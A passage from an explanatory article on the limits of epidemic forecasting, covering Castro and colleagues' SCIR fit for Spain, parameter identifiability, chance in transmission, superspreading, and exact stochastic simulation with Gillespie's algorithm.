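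These rates also imply an R0 of 20, far above the usual estimates for COVID-19 in 2020, and an average of 48 days before a case recovers or dies. Castro and colleagues call the parameters of such simple models "effective", meaning that they make the curve fit but need not equal anything a clinician could measure.

### The forecast for Spain

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020, treating 11 March, when schools closed, as the start of the lockdown. They used Bayesian statistics, starting with a range of plausible values for each parameter (the prior) and using the data to assign a probability to each combination of values (the posterior). The model fitted past cases well, but its 95% interval for future cases ranged from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially. The posterior gave only a 26% probability that the epidemic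 would peak under the measures then in force.

Active cases peaked around 18 April. That does not refute the forecast, since outcomes with a probability of 26% happen often, and conditions changed as soon as the data ended. On 30 March the government closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks, which Castro and colleagues think may have been an important cause of the peak.

Even after the peak, the forecasts did not become steadily more certain as Castro and colleagues added days of data. They refitted the model to data up to 18 April and again up to 9 May, and actual cases diverged from the most likely path after about two weeks. They also estimated when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000. The possible dates covered about three months, centred on the end of October 2020, by which time Spain was in a second wave.

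Some other models would have given narrower forecasts because they rule out one of the outcomes in advance. A logistic curve always levels off, and models in which nobody leaves confinement (p = 0) always predict that lockdown will stop the epidemic. Castro and colleagues mention a variant of one such model that produced very precise predictions for Spain, which its developers later had to revise.

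### The test on perfect data

To separate bad data from other causes of forecast failure, Castro and colleagues generated an artificial epidemic from their own equations, using the median Spanish rates, and fitted the model to the growing phase. The data were complete and free of noise, and the model was the one that had generated them, but the fit still gave a wide range of possible futures. It gave inhibition a 3% chance, although the true rates led to mitigation. Castro and colleagues conclude that wrong or incomplete data are not why forecasts fail in the medium term.

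The test does not fully support that conclusion. Statisticians call a model structurally identifiable if only one set of parameters is consistent with noise-free data. The SCIR model meets this condition when the forecaster has both series that Castro and colleagues used, active cases and the daily total of recoveries and deaths. Dividing the second series by the first gives γ. The growth rate before the lockdown is β − γ, which gives β. When the lockdown begins, the growth rate starts to fall at a speed of βq, which gives q. The pace at which this fall levels off gives p + q, which then gives p. Exact data would therefore determine all four rates, and the equations would predict a single course for the epidemic.

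The fan appeared because the fitting method assumed that each count contains a random error, and estimated the typical size of that error along with the rates. Castro and colleagues gave the precision of the counts (one divided by the error variance) a gamma prior with both parameters set to 0.01. This prior is vague for noisy data, but it prevents the estimated error from shrinking to zero. Even if the curve passed through all 29 daily values in the Spanish fit, the average posterior precision would be (0.01 + 14.5)/0.01, or 1,451, which corresponds to an error of about 2.6% in each daily count.

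An error of 2.6% is more than twice the largest gap between the two Spanish curves described above, so a fit that allows for it cannot rule out the wrong curve. The forecast fan is also wide because the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under given parameter values, is nearly flat along certain combinations of p and q. If the likelihood were steep, an error of 2.6% would have little effect on the forecast. The fan would also be roughly a hundred times narrower, at least over the next few weeks, if the assumed error were a hundred times smaller.

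The test shows extreme sensitivity to small errors. For a health ministry, this is nearly the same as unpredictability, because no surveillance system counts infections to within 2.6%. Even when the reporting fraction is known to be one in five, a count of 200 reported cases has a typical error of about 6% from chance alone.

### Why early data leave the parameters loose

The same weakness appears in the standard SEIR model, which is also structurally identifiable. In *Identifiability of infection model parameters early in an epidemic*, Sauer, Berry and colleagues (2020) simulated 100 days of an epidemic without noise and tried to recover β, σ and γ from the daily case reports. They ran a computer search from 1,000 starting guesses, each about 50% away from the true values. With data from days 50 to 100, more than 95% of the searches found the parameters to within 0.1%. With data from the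 first 50 days, the searches ended at widely scattered values. A Bayesian method that allowed for noise in the counts also failed on the early data, even though these data had none. In another test, the estimates became accurate only as the data approached the epidemic's peak.

The formula that links R0 to the growth rate explains why. Written in terms of β, it is

β = (r + σ)(r + γ)/σ

A forecaster can estimate the growth rate r from early cases. For any σ and γ, this equation gives a β that produces the same growth. These combinations form a surface in the three-dimensional parameter space, and all of them give almost the same early curve once the starting numbers are adjusted. A single growth rate therefore fits a wide range of R0, as it did for SARS in 2003. In one of Sauer and colleagues' examples, the epidemic grows at 0.142 per day, the exposed stage averages five days and the infectious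 stage two, and R0 is 2.2. If both stages averaged five days, the same growth rate would give an R0 of 2.9.

The first few days contain slightly more information. Until the exposed and infectious groups settle into a constant ratio, the number of infectious people is the sum of a growing exponential and a quickly shrinking one. Measuring both exponentials exactly would reduce the surface to a curve. But in this example the second exponential shrinks at 0.84 per day, so it is gone within a week, when counts are usually noisiest. After that, only the gradual loss of susceptible people can distinguish the parameter sets. When 1% of the population has caught the disease, that loss has reduced transmission by 1%.

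The surface is also useful, because if contact tracing establishes σ and γ, early cases are enough to determine β. Sauer and colleagues also ran 30 simulations in which they changed all three parameters at random by about 10%, and another 30 in which they changed σ and γ but chose β to stay on the surface. The second group stayed much closer to the original epidemic. A forecaster who varies each parameter independently will therefore overstate the uncertainty about the next few weeks, because most of the combinations are inconsistent with the growth already observed.

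Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, studied practical identifiability, the ability to tell parameter values apart using noisy data. In an SIR model, infections first grow at the rate β − γ, so adding the same amount to both β and γ leaves early growth unchanged. The researchers simulated an epidemic with an R0 of 3 in a population of 10 million and fitted the model to 1,000 noisy versions of the data. The estimates of β and γ lay along a narrow line on which β − γ was nearly constant, but the estimates of R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. The data ran until more than half the population had been infected, but the noise was severe, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 cases a day, more than the number of new infections on any day before about day 85.

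Their analysis of New York City is a better guide to real conditions. They fitted the model repeatedly to daily reported cases from 29 February to 14 March 2020, each time assuming a different reporting fraction.

| Assumed reporting fraction | β per day | γ per day | β − γ | R0 | Implied infectious period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.69 | 19.03 | 0.66 | 1.03 | 1.3 hours |
| 5% | 4.82 | 4.22 | 0.60 | 1.14 | 5.7 hours |
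| 10% | 2.20 | 1.58 | 0.62 | 1.39 | 15 hours |
| 25% | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 3.58 | 4.2 days |

The growth rate hardly changes from row to row, but R0 depends almost entirely on the assumption. In this model, the slope of the case curve gives β − γ. Only the curve's height can give β separately, and it also depends on the reporting fraction and the number of people infected at the start. Outside knowledge helps by ruling out implausible values, such as an infectious period of only an hour for COVID-19. Even the growth rate of about 0.6 per day is a doubtful measure of transmission, because the city was expanding its testing during those two weeks.

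Melikechi and colleagues also calculated how the smallest detectable difference between two sets of parameters depends on the data. When noise is proportional to the number of infectious people, that difference is proportional to the noise level and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of days observed. Halving the noise level therefore halves the difference, whereas doubling the number of days reduces it by only about 30%. With no noise, the test always finds the correct parameters. The formula assumes that the forecaster already knows the reporting fraction and the initial number of infections, so it understates the smallest detectable difference for a new disease. Even so, it implies that better data would help.

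*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* projected the final number of cases in Brazil's Zika epidemic of 2015 and 2016. The projections converged only when the data extended slightly beyond the turning point, but they converged sooner when the modellers supplied a turning point from other knowledge. Mosquitoes become scarce in Brazil from May each year, so the epidemic was likely to turn before then.

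### Evidence that outbreaks are predictable

Scarpino and Petri (2017), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, came to a more hopeful conclusion without fitting a transmission model. They analysed more than 25 years of weekly reports from US states on nine diseases, among them measles, influenza, polio and dengue. Their measure, permutation entropy, uses only the order of successive values. Three weekly counts can occur in six orders, such as lowest, middle, highest. If P(k) is the share of three-week sequences that have order k, then

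H = −Σ P(k) log P(k) / log 6

H is 1 when all six orders are equally common, as in pure noise, and 0 when only one occurs. Scarpino and Petri define predictability as 1 − H. They also calculated the entropy of longer patterns and used the length that gave the lowest entropy.

All nine diseases were highly predictable over short periods and became less so as the series grew longer. Most were still predictable over the length of a single outbreak. Before the vaccine, measles in Texas alternated between years that were nearly as regular as a sine wave and years that resembled random noise. When vaccination began, the order of the weekly counts became less regular.

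A longer record can make a disease less predictable. According to an article from Northeastern University, this is because outbreaks do not all follow the same rules. People may behave differently, a strain may be unusually virulent, or a vaccine may arrive. In Scarpino and Petri's tests, simple random models with fixed rules, built from the same data, did not reproduce this loss of predictability, which suggests that the rules changed over time or that the past has a long-lasting influence on the present.

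This result is compatible with the Spanish one because permutation entropy ignores the size of the counts. Suppose cases rise every week for 30 weeks and then fall every week for 30 weeks. Almost every three-week sequence is either rising or falling, so H is about log 2/log 6, or 0.39, and predictability is about 0.61. Both values would be the same if every count were ten times as large. During the rise alone, predictability is 1, the maximum, even though the data may not indicate when the rise will end. Scarpino and Petri show that outbreaks contain regular patterns that a good model could use, but their measure does not show how high the peak will be, which hospitals also need to know.

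### The comparison with weather

Castro and colleagues compare epidemics to weather, citing the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who showed that tiny differences in the state of the atmosphere can grow into entirely different weather. In a chaotic system like the atmosphere, a small error in the starting state grows exponentially even if the equations and parameters are perfect. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that their epidemic model is not chaotic, but small errors can grow quickly in it too.

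More accurate data can extend an epidemic forecast much further than a forecast of a chaotic system. In an epidemic growing at 0.2 per day, a 1% error in current infections shifts the predicted peak by little more than an hour. An error of 0.02 per day in the growth rate matters far more, making the forecast wrong by a factor of two after 35 days. Reducing that error to 0.002 per day extends the time to 347 days, longer than many epidemics last. In a chaotic system whose errors double every three days, measuring the starting state ten times as accurately extends the forecast by only ten days.

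Some epidemic models are chaotic, mostly those that follow a disease over many years as births or fading immunity replenish the susceptible population. *Prediction and Predictability in Population Biology* (Stollenwerk, Mateus et al., 2015) describes a two-strain dengue model in which a first infection changes how a person contributes to later transmission. Two simulations with identical parameters and slightly different starting values stayed close for about eight years and then diverged completely.

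Stollenwerk and colleagues also fitted a simple equation to the yearly peaks of measles in New York City before vaccination. With one parameter set to 400, the model can either settle into a regular three-year cycle or behave chaotically, depending on its starting conditions. At the best-fitting value, 410, the chaos is temporary and the model always ends up in the cycle. Random disturbances can push such an epidemic from one kind of behaviour to the other, so the same disease may be easy to forecast in some years and hard in others. This does not apply to the first wave of a new disease, which is usually over before chaos could have much effect.

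### How much of the blame belongs to the data

In their preprint, *Predictability*, Castro and colleagues called unpredictability "intrinsic, not due to incomplete or wrong data". Taken literally, this goes further than their own simulation allows. Their position is milder elsewhere. One section of the published paper is headed "Better Data Are Necessary, but Not Sufficient", and they end by calling for an international research programme with better observation and accurate public data. In the essay *The Uncertain Future in How a Virus Spreads*, Manrubia, one of Castro's three co-authors, attributes unpredictability both to a lack of reliable data and to small differences in how infectious a virus is, which can have exponentially large effects.

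Researchers who blame poor data for failed forecasts are describing much the same problem as those who blame the sensitivity of the epidemic curve. In Faranda and colleagues' test of the last reported count, it took both an error in the count and the curve's sensitivity to that error to ruin the forecast. The two groups disagree over whether surveillance could ever become accurate enough, and before the peak it probably could not. Better counts would still help because they improve estimates of the growth rate, on which forecasts for the next week or two mainly depend.

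Two kinds of uncertainty would remain even with perfect counts. One is what people and governments will do next. Even the most accurate record of Spain's epidemic up to 29 March could not have shown how well closing businesses the next day would work. The other is chance in transmission, which limits how precisely anyone can predict the size of an outbreak "regardless of the quality of information" (Drake, 2005, *Fundamental Limits to the Precision of Early Warning Systems for Epidemics*). Stollenwerk and colleagues compared this chance variation with parameter uncertainty in a model where people can catch the disease repeatedly. With few data points, uncertainty about the infection rate made the forecast much wider than chance alone would have. As they added data, the difference shrank, but the variation due to chance remained.

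## What changes when the number of new infections in each step is random?

Chance in transmission would limit forecasts even if case counts were perfect. One of the oldest ways to model this chance is to make the number of new infections in each step random. Lowell Reed and Wade Hampton Frost of Johns Hopkins University built such a model in the 1920s. They taught it for two decades before the mathematics appeared in print, and Reed demonstrated it on television with coloured marbles.

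### From the Reed–Frost chain to a daily step

The Reed–Frost model moves forward one generation at a time. Each infectious person infects each susceptible person with probability p, independently of everyone else, and then recovers with lasting immunity. A susceptible person escapes all I infectious people with probability (1 − p)^I, so the number of new infections is a random draw from

Binomial(S, 1 − (1 − p)^I)

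The number of new infections in each step has the same distribution as the number of heads in S tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − (1 − p)^I. The newly infected people form the next infectious generation, and the chain ends when a step produces no new infections.

In a household with one infectious person, four susceptible people and p = 0.25, a deterministic model predicts exactly one new infection. The Reed–Frost model gives a 32% chance of none, a 42% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. If two people catch the disease, the next draw has two infectious people and two susceptible ones, so the first draw affects every later one.

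The formula also avoids counting a person twice when they meet two infectious people. Deterministic models of the time, such as H. E. Soper's model of measles, made new infections proportional to S times I. With 20 susceptible people, 15 infectious people and p = 0.1, that rule gives 30 new infections, more than the 20 people available. The Reed–Frost formula gives an average of about 16.

Surveillance data come by day or week, so forecasters need steps of calendar time instead of generations. In the SIR model, each susceptible person faces infection at a rate of βI/N. The probability of escaping for a short time dt is exp(−βI dt/N), and the probability that an infectious person has not yet recovered is exp(−γ dt). One step of a stochastic SIR model therefore consists of two draws:

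new infections ~ Binomial(S, 1 − exp(−βI dt/N))

recoveries ~ Binomial(I, 1 − exp(−γ dt))

The computer subtracts the new infections from S, adds them to I, subtracts the recoveries from I and repeats. The step must be short compared with the infectious period, because the formula holds I constant during each step.

In a city of 1,000,000 people with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 per day, 10 infectious people cause an average of four new infections in a day. The standard deviation is two, or 50% of the average, so a day with one new infection or eight would not be unusual. When 10,000 people are infectious, the average is about 3,900 and the standard deviation is 62, or 1.6%. Most of the debate about whether forecasters need this kind of randomness concerns this drop in relative variation.

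While few people have caught the disease, the binomial draw is almost the same as a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean βI dt. That draw is equivalent to the sum of I independent Poisson draws with mean β dt, one for each infectious person, so the modeller can treat each infectious person as the root of a separate family tree. This is called a branching process. The approximation fails once infections in one tree leave noticeably fewer susceptible people for the others. In *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series*, Boudreau and St-Onge (2026) simulated an epidemic in a population like California's, starting with about 100 infections and an R0 of 1.5. Under a cautious theoretical criterion, the approximation is safe until the number infected exceeds the square root of the population, which happened on day 38, but its average did not differ from the full model's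 by 5% until day 91.

### Superspreading

Under a Poisson distribution, the number of people each infected person infects varies only by chance. Real variation is larger, because some people have many more contacts or shed much more virus than others. Superspreading means that a small share of infected people cause a large share of infections.

Modellers usually represent it with a negative binomial distribution. Each person has an individual expected number of secondary cases, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean R, and the actual number is a Poisson draw around that expectation. The variance is

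R + R²/k

where k is the dispersion parameter. A small k means strong superspreading, and a very large k gives back the Poisson distribution, whose variance is R.

For COVID-19, Penn and colleagues used a k of 0.53. With R = 2, that value implies the following:

| | Poisson | Negative binomial, k = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of secondary cases | 2 | 9.5 |
| Share of people who infect nobody | 14% | 44% |
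| Share who infect four or more | 14% | 20% |
| Share of all infections those people cause | 32% | 69% |
| Share who infect ten or more | under 0.01% | 3.5% |

The binomial SIR model already contains some of this variation because its infectious periods vary in length. As a result, the number of secondary cases follows a negative binomial distribution with k = 1. To represent stronger superspreading, a modeller can draw each step's new infections from a negative binomial distribution instead of a binomial one.

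Superspreading matters most when few people are infectious. If I infectious people each independently cause a random number of secondary cases, the standard deviation of the total divided by its mean is the square root of (1/R + 1/k)/I. For 10 people with R = 2 and k = 0.53, this ratio is 49%, compared with 22% for the Poisson distribution. For 10,000 people, the ratios are 1.5% and 0.7%.

### Why chance averages out in a large outbreak

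The same reasoning gives the spread of an epidemic over many steps. Let M be the average number of infectious people across many repetitions of the same epidemic, and V the variance between them. During early growth, M = I0 exp(rt), where I0 is the number at the start and r = β − γ. The variance follows

dV/dt = 2rV + (β + γ)M

The first term is the growth of differences that already exist, since an epidemic that is 10% ahead stays 10% ahead as both multiply. New differences come from the second term, because each infection or recovery happens at a random moment. Solving the equation and dividing by M² gives the squared relative spread:

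V/M² = (β + γ)/((β − γ)I0) × (1 − exp(−rt))

The last factor soon approaches 1, so the squared relative spread tends to (β + γ)/((β − γ)I0). With β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, it reaches 94% of this limit in two weeks, so nearly all the relative spread comes from the period when the numbers are smallest. Dangerfield, Ross and Keeling (2008), in *Integrating stochasticity and network structure into an epidemic model*, found the same pattern in a model where people can catch the disease repeatedly, with the standard deviation growing at the same rate as infections during early growth.

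Morris, Maclean and Black (2024), in *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models*, show what this early luck does later. Once an epidemic has many infections, it follows the deterministic curve closely, but earlier or later than expected. An epidemic with a relative lead of W over the average runs ln(W)/r days ahead of it. Chance in the first weeks thus moves the peak in time and hardly changes its height. For the example rates, the limiting spread and the resulting standard deviation of the peak date are:

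| Infectious people at the start | Relative spread in later infections | Spread in the date of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 3.3 days |
| 100 | 17% | 21 hours |
| 1,000 | 5.5% | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.7% | 2 hours |

If the epidemic begins with a single person and does not die out, the standard deviation of the peak date is 6.4 days. Morris and colleagues use the shift to save computing time. They solve the deterministic equations once, make many copies of the curve and move each copy by a random number of days. In their tests with an SEIR model, the distribution of shifts differed clearly from the one in full simulations for a population of 1,000, but only slightly for one of 10,000.

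This is the main reason to think a deterministic model is good enough for a large outbreak. If a forecast starts with 10,000 infectious people, simulating chance in transmission adds an uncertainty of 1.7%, far less than a small error in the growth rate would cause within weeks. The same argument holds for a disease that has settled at a steady level. In one of Dangerfield and colleagues' simulations, with 100,000 people who each had five contacts, about 55,000 were infected at any time, with a standard deviation of about 224, or 0.4%.

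The effect of randomness on a forecast depends on the number of infections in the place the forecast covers. If 10,000 infectious people live in 1,000 towns, with 10 in each, and the towns have little contact, the national forecast has a spread of 1.7% but each town's forecast has a spread of 55%. A hospital with a small catchment area may therefore need a stochastic model when the health ministry does not.

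The formula also assumes that anyone can meet anyone. Dangerfield and colleagues compared random mixing with a network in which everyone has the same fixed number of contacts, and matched the two models' growth rates. The variance during growth was usually lower in the network, though generally by less than a factor of two. They suggest this is because a person who happens to infect many contacts early has fewer left to infect later. Their network had no unusually well-connected people, who would probably increase the variance.

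### What chance does to early estimates

A new outbreak has few cases, so chance affects both the forecast and the estimate of R0 behind it. Taylor, Dushoff and Weitz (2018), in *Stochasticity and the limits to confidence when estimating R0 of Ebola*, simulated 10,000 Ebola-like epidemics with identical parameters, each starting from one infectious person. Infections were expected to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 21 days. They kept the 58% of runs that reached 50 cases and followed them for another 42 days. By then, case numbers varied by more than 40% in either direction. In the central 95% of these runs, the fitted growth time ranged from 17 to 30 days.

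Taylor and colleagues then worked backwards from a growth time of 20 days in a single outbreak to the values of R0 that could have produced it. These ranged from 1.80 to 2.45, with a best estimate of 2.10, even though the simulated counts were complete and the other parameters were known.

They applied the method to West African data up to 7 September 2014 and also allowed for uncertainty about how many infections came from contact with the dead. For Guinea, the 95% interval for R0 was 1.04 to 1.42, about 19 times as wide as an early estimate from a deterministic model, 1.50 to 1.52. Even with the wider intervals, the forecasts could still fail if behaviour changed. Over the next eight weeks, reported cases stayed within the projected range in Guinea and Sierra Leone but fell well below it in Liberia, where transmission had probably already slowed.

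### The case for chance in larger epidemics

Penn and colleagues argue that chance remains important well beyond the first few cases. Their model is a branching process in which someone infected on day l causes new infections on day t at rate ρ(t)ν(t − l). ρ(t) is a time-varying reproduction rate shared by the whole population and closely related to Rt, and ν(t − l) describes how infectious the person is t − l days after infection. The infectious period is random, and the number of secondary cases is either Poisson or negative binomial.

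They derive an equation for V(t, l), the variance on day t in the number of infected people descended from someone infected on day l. It has three parts. One comes from the random length of the infectious period and another from the random number of secondary cases. The third is

∫ V(t, l + u) ρ(l + u) ν(u) [1 − G(u)] du

where the integral runs over u, the days since the original person's infection, and 1 − G(u) is the probability that this person is still infectious. Each secondary case starts a new epidemic with its own variance, and the integral adds these variances up. Uncertainty therefore passes from one generation to the next.

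Penn and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated epidemic in two waves. They knew every parameter exactly and used a Poisson distribution for the number of people each case infects, so there was no superspreading. The second wave was smaller on average than the first but had a larger variance, because random differences from the first wave carried over into it. The variance carried over from earlier infections soon became the largest of the three parts of the total variance.

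They also prove that the variance in the number of infections exceeds the mean even without superspreading, as soon as the epidemic can have reached a third generation. A simpler model that counts whole generations shows why. Suppose each case causes a Poisson number of secondary cases with mean R. Starting from one case, the number of cases in the second generation has mean R and variance R. In the third generation, the mean is R², but the variance is R² + R³. The extra R³ arises because the number of people who can infect others is itself random.

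This proof does not refute the argument for deterministic models. If the mean is 10,000 infections and the variance equals the mean, the standard deviation is 100, or 1% of the mean, so the spread can still be negligible when the variance is somewhat larger. The spread is large in their examples mainly because the branching process starts from one person. A large spread does not require superspreading, as they say, but it does depend heavily on the number of infections at the start.

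Their stronger point is about epidemics that stay near Rt = 1. In the SIR model, the limit of the squared relative spread can also be written as (R0 + 1)/((R0 − 1)I0), with Rt in place of R0 once some people are immune. The factor multiplying 1/I0 is 3 when the reproduction number is 2, but 11 when it is 1.2 and 41 when it is 1.05. At exactly 1 there is no limit, because the average number of infections stays level while chance events keep accumulating. The squared relative spread is then (β + γ)t/I0, which grows as long as the epidemic lasts. With β and γ both 0.2 per day and 100 infectious people at the start, the relative spread is 49% after 60 days, compared with a maximum of 17% in the growing epidemic. If Rt is below 1, the relative spread grows even faster.

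Penn and colleagues note that chance would matter less if Rt stayed well above 1, but they consider this rare because immunity, caution and control measures tend to bring Rt back towards 1. Chance is therefore important in outbreaks of a few hundred infections under partial control. In a national epidemic with 10,000 infectious people, the same 60 days at Rt = 1 give a spread of only 5%, if people mix at random.

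#### SARS in Hong Kong and COVID-19 in the UK

Penn and colleagues applied their model to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, using 114 daily counts of symptom onsets. They estimated how ρ changed over time and then simulated the outbreak again from its beginning. With ρ at the upper end of its 95% interval, the outbreak could have died out or grown to more than six times its actual size. With ρ at the lower end, it would at most have reached about its actual size.

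The sixfold figure reflects both a pessimistic estimate of ρ and chance from the first day onwards. A forecast from day 60 is closer to what a health department would have needed. Penn and colleagues simulated forward from that day, holding ρ constant at values between 0.38 and 0.83. Including chance made the forecast's uncertainty 1.3 times as large as it was with parameter uncertainty alone. The narrower forecast still included the actual outcome.

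For the UK, they asked how many COVID-19 deaths someone without death data could have expected by 16 March 2020. They started the epidemic on 31 January, set R0 between 2 and 4, used the negative binomial distribution with k = 0.53 and assumed that 0.9% of infected people die. The actual number of deaths fell within the range produced by parameter uncertainty alone. With chance included, more than four times as many deaths were possible. Even if all transmission had stopped on 17 March, the upper limit for deaths among people already infected was 2.5 times the number that occurred.

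The UK simulation probably overstates the role of chance, because it included no infections arriving from abroad after the start. Travellers brought the virus into the country many times in February and March, and much of the randomness in individual introductions averages out when there are many of them. Penn and colleagues acknowledge that assuming random mixing overestimates uncertainty, but that the social and behavioural differences they left out could increase it. Their results are a good reason to include chance in worst-case estimates made in the first weeks. The factor of 1.3 on day 60 of the SARS outbreak is a better guide to how much chance adds once an epidemic is well under way.

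### Chance compared with other sources of noise

Gourieroux and Lu (2020), in *SIR Model with Stochastic Transmission*, compared chance in who catches the disease with rate noise, meaning random change in the transmission rate. They call rate noise "intrinsic" uncertainty and chance in a finite population "observational", a label that can mislead because it does not refer to missed or late reports. New infections and recoveries in their model are binomial, as in the stochastic SIR step, with a Poisson approximation for large populations.

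One of their simulations followed 50,000 people for 400 days with an initial R0 of 2, by which time the epidemic had passed its peak. Across 50 repetitions, the number of infectious people on day 400 varied about as much without chance in individual infections as with it, so rate noise caused nearly all the variation. In another simulation, with an R0 of 1.2 and a population of 5 million, the epidemic was still at an early stage on day 400, and chance in individual infections caused most of the variation. Part of this contrast comes from the model's design. The transmission rate starts at a known value and varies only as people lose susceptibility, so rate noise could have almost no effect early on. The effect of chance in individual infections shrinks as infections increase, regardless of that design choice.

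According to Taylor and colleagues, observation noise also becomes more important relative to chance in transmission as an epidemic grows. Some observation noise, such as chance in which infections are reported, averages out just as chance in transmission does. But a laboratory backlog that delays a tenth of all reports makes the count 10% too low whether there are 100 infections or 100,000. When counts are large, a forecaster usually gains more from modelling such reporting errors than from simulating individual infections.

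Chance also has less time to act as the peak approaches. Rojas-Venegas, Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum-like approaches unveil the intrinsic limits of predictability in compartmental models*, measured this without running repeated simulations. They borrowed notation from quantum physics to write an equation for the probability of every possible combination of susceptible and infectious people. They then made forecasts from successive points on a deterministic SIR curve and calculated the entropy of the number infectious at the time of the expected peak:

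H = −Σ P(I) log P(I)

Entropy is zero when only one outcome is possible and rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes. The entropy of the forecasts rose slightly at first, because the earliest ones included a substantial chance that the epidemic would die out, which made one outcome, zero infections, fairly likely. It then fell steadily and reached zero at the peak.

The final value is zero by construction, because a forecast made at the peak with perfect knowledge of current infections has nothing left to predict. The gradual fall before it is more informative, but the simulated population had only 100 people, far fewer than most forecasts cover. A population of 100 has 5,151 possible combinations of susceptible and infectious counts, while a population of a million has about 500 billion, too many for this method to store. In a larger population, the spread would be much narrower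 at each stage once many people were infectious.

### Calculating the spread without simulation

Running a stochastic model thousands of times for every candidate value of R0 can take too long for routine forecasting. Boudreau and St-Onge offer a faster method that uses probability generating functions. If P(n) is the probability that n people are infectious, the generating function is

Ψ(x) = Σ P(n) xⁿ

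so the whole distribution is stored in the coefficients of one function. For a single infectious person, one step of the model gives

G(x) = [μ + (1 − μ)x] exp(β(x − 1))

The bracket represents recovery, which has probability μ in each step, and the exponential represents a Poisson number of new infections with mean β. Each infectious person gives rise to an independent copy of the same random process, so replacing x in Ψ(x) with G(x) moves the whole epidemic forward by one step.

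Boudreau and St-Onge add variables that track newly infectious people and the share of them that surveillance reports, so the function describes weekly reported cases directly. Because extracting every probability would take too long when there are many weeks, they calculate only the means, variances and correlations, and choose a lognormal distribution that matches them. Estimating the reproduction number from four weeks of simulated data took 0.3 seconds, compared with 3.5 minutes for a standard method based on repeated simulation. Across 1,000 simulated outbreaks, the prediction intervals for the following two weeks had the correct coverage.

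The simulated outbreaks came from the same kind of model as the forecasts, with known parameters. Boudreau and St-Onge also forecast real influenza hospital admissions in US states, using data through November 2024. In California, all four weekly totals for December fell within the 98% prediction interval. In some other states the model missed the start of the epidemic, and its intervals were generally too narrow.

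The formula for relative spread helps to explain why. The California fit gave a reproduction number of 1.20 and about 1,900 infections at the start of the season. With those values, chance in transmission produces a spread of only about 8%. Boudreau and St-Onge say their model leaves out behaviour, seasonality and detailed population structure, among other things. Errors from these sources affect many people at once, so they do not average out as the number of infections grows.

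## What changes when the waiting times between events are random?

A daily binomial draw gives the number of people who recover in a day. A modeller can instead draw the time until each infection or recovery, which requires choosing a distribution for those times. Such a choice is already implicit in the ordinary SEIR equations.

### Why constant rates imply exponential periods

In the SEIR model, infectious people recover at rate γ however long they have been infectious, so the probability of still being infectious after t days is exp(−γt). The infectious period therefore has an exponential distribution, as does the latent period, with rate σ. Someone who has already been infectious for ten days will, on average, remain infectious for as long as someone who became infectious this morning.

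If infectious periods were exponentially distributed with a mean of five days, 18% of people would recover within the first day, 14% would stay infectious for more than ten days, and 5% for more than fifteen. Wearing, Rohani and Keeling (2005), in *Appropriate Models for the Management of Infectious Diseases*, call this distribution unrealistic for most infections. The chance of recovery is usually small at first and rises as the infection nears its typical duration, so real infectious periods cluster around their mean.

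### Gillespie's algorithm

Exponential waiting times do have one great advantage, which is that a computer can simulate them exactly. Gillespie (1977), in *Exact Stochastic Simulation of Coupled Chemical Reactions*, described the standard method for molecules. According to Masuda and Vestergaard (2021), in *Gillespie algorithms for stochastic multiagent dynamics in populations and networks*, the statistician Maurice Bartlett had already simulated an SIR epidemic in the same way in 1953. For a city of 1,000,000 people with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 per day and 10 infectious people, the steps are:

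1. Add up the rates of all possible events. Infections occur at a rate of βSI/N, or 4 a day, and recoveries at γI, or 2 a day, so the total rate is 6 a day.
2. Draw the waiting time until the next event from an exponential distribution with that rate. The computer picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and sets the wait to −ln(u)/6. The average wait is four hours. If u is 0.3, the wait is 0.2 days, or 4.8 hours.
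3. Choose the event, with probabilities proportional to the rates. Here it is an infection with probability 4/6 and a recovery with probability 2/6.
4. Update the numbers and the clock. After an infection, S falls by one, I rises to 11 and the total rate becomes 6.6 a day. The computer then returns to step 1, and stops when nobody is infectious.

The method relies on two properties of exponential waiting times. If several independent waits run at once, the time until the first one ends is also exponential, with a rate equal to the sum of their rates. And because the time already waited does not affect the time remaining, the computer can redraw all the waiting times after each event.

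Gillespie's algorithm is exact, meaning that it adds no error of its own to the model. Masuda and Vestergaard compared it with a method that checks for events in short time steps, using a population of 100 and a mean infectious period of 5 time units. With steps of 0.1 units, the step method underestimated the peak and took about 300 milliseconds per run, compared with 10 for Gillespie's algorithm.

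Exact simulation loses its speed advantage in a large epidemic. Gillespie notes that computing time is roughly proportional to the number of events. An epidemic that infects 797,000 people has about 1.6 million infections and recoveries, while daily binomial steps would need only a few hundred draws. Exact simulation is therefore most useful for small outbreaks.

### Making the periods more regular

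The method of stages makes infectious periods more realistic while keeping exponential waits. The modeller divides the infectious group into n stages, and each person passes through them in order, leaving each one at rate nγ. The mean infectious period is still 1/γ, but very short periods become rare because nobody can skip a stage. The total time has an Erlang distribution, which is a gamma distribution with a whole number as its shape parameter. Its standard deviation is the mean divided by √n, so the period approaches a fixed length as n grows. For a mean of 5 days, the standard deviation is 5 days with one stage, 2.5 days with four and 0.5 days with 100.

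Gillespie's algorithm still applies if each move between stages is treated as another type of event. *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2015) used stages for the incubation period of Ebola but kept the infectious period exponentially distributed. *Generalised Gillespie Algorithms for Simulations in a Rule-Based Epidemiological Model Framework* (2022) instead builds fixed delays into the algorithm, for events such as release from isolation after a set time.

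The assumed distribution of infectious periods affects the whole epidemic curve. Wearing and colleagues simulated an SIR epidemic with an R0 of 5 and a mean infectious period of one week. With exponentially distributed periods, the epidemic took off much more slowly than with regular ones, lasted almost twice as long and had a peak about 56% as high.

### From the growth rate to R0

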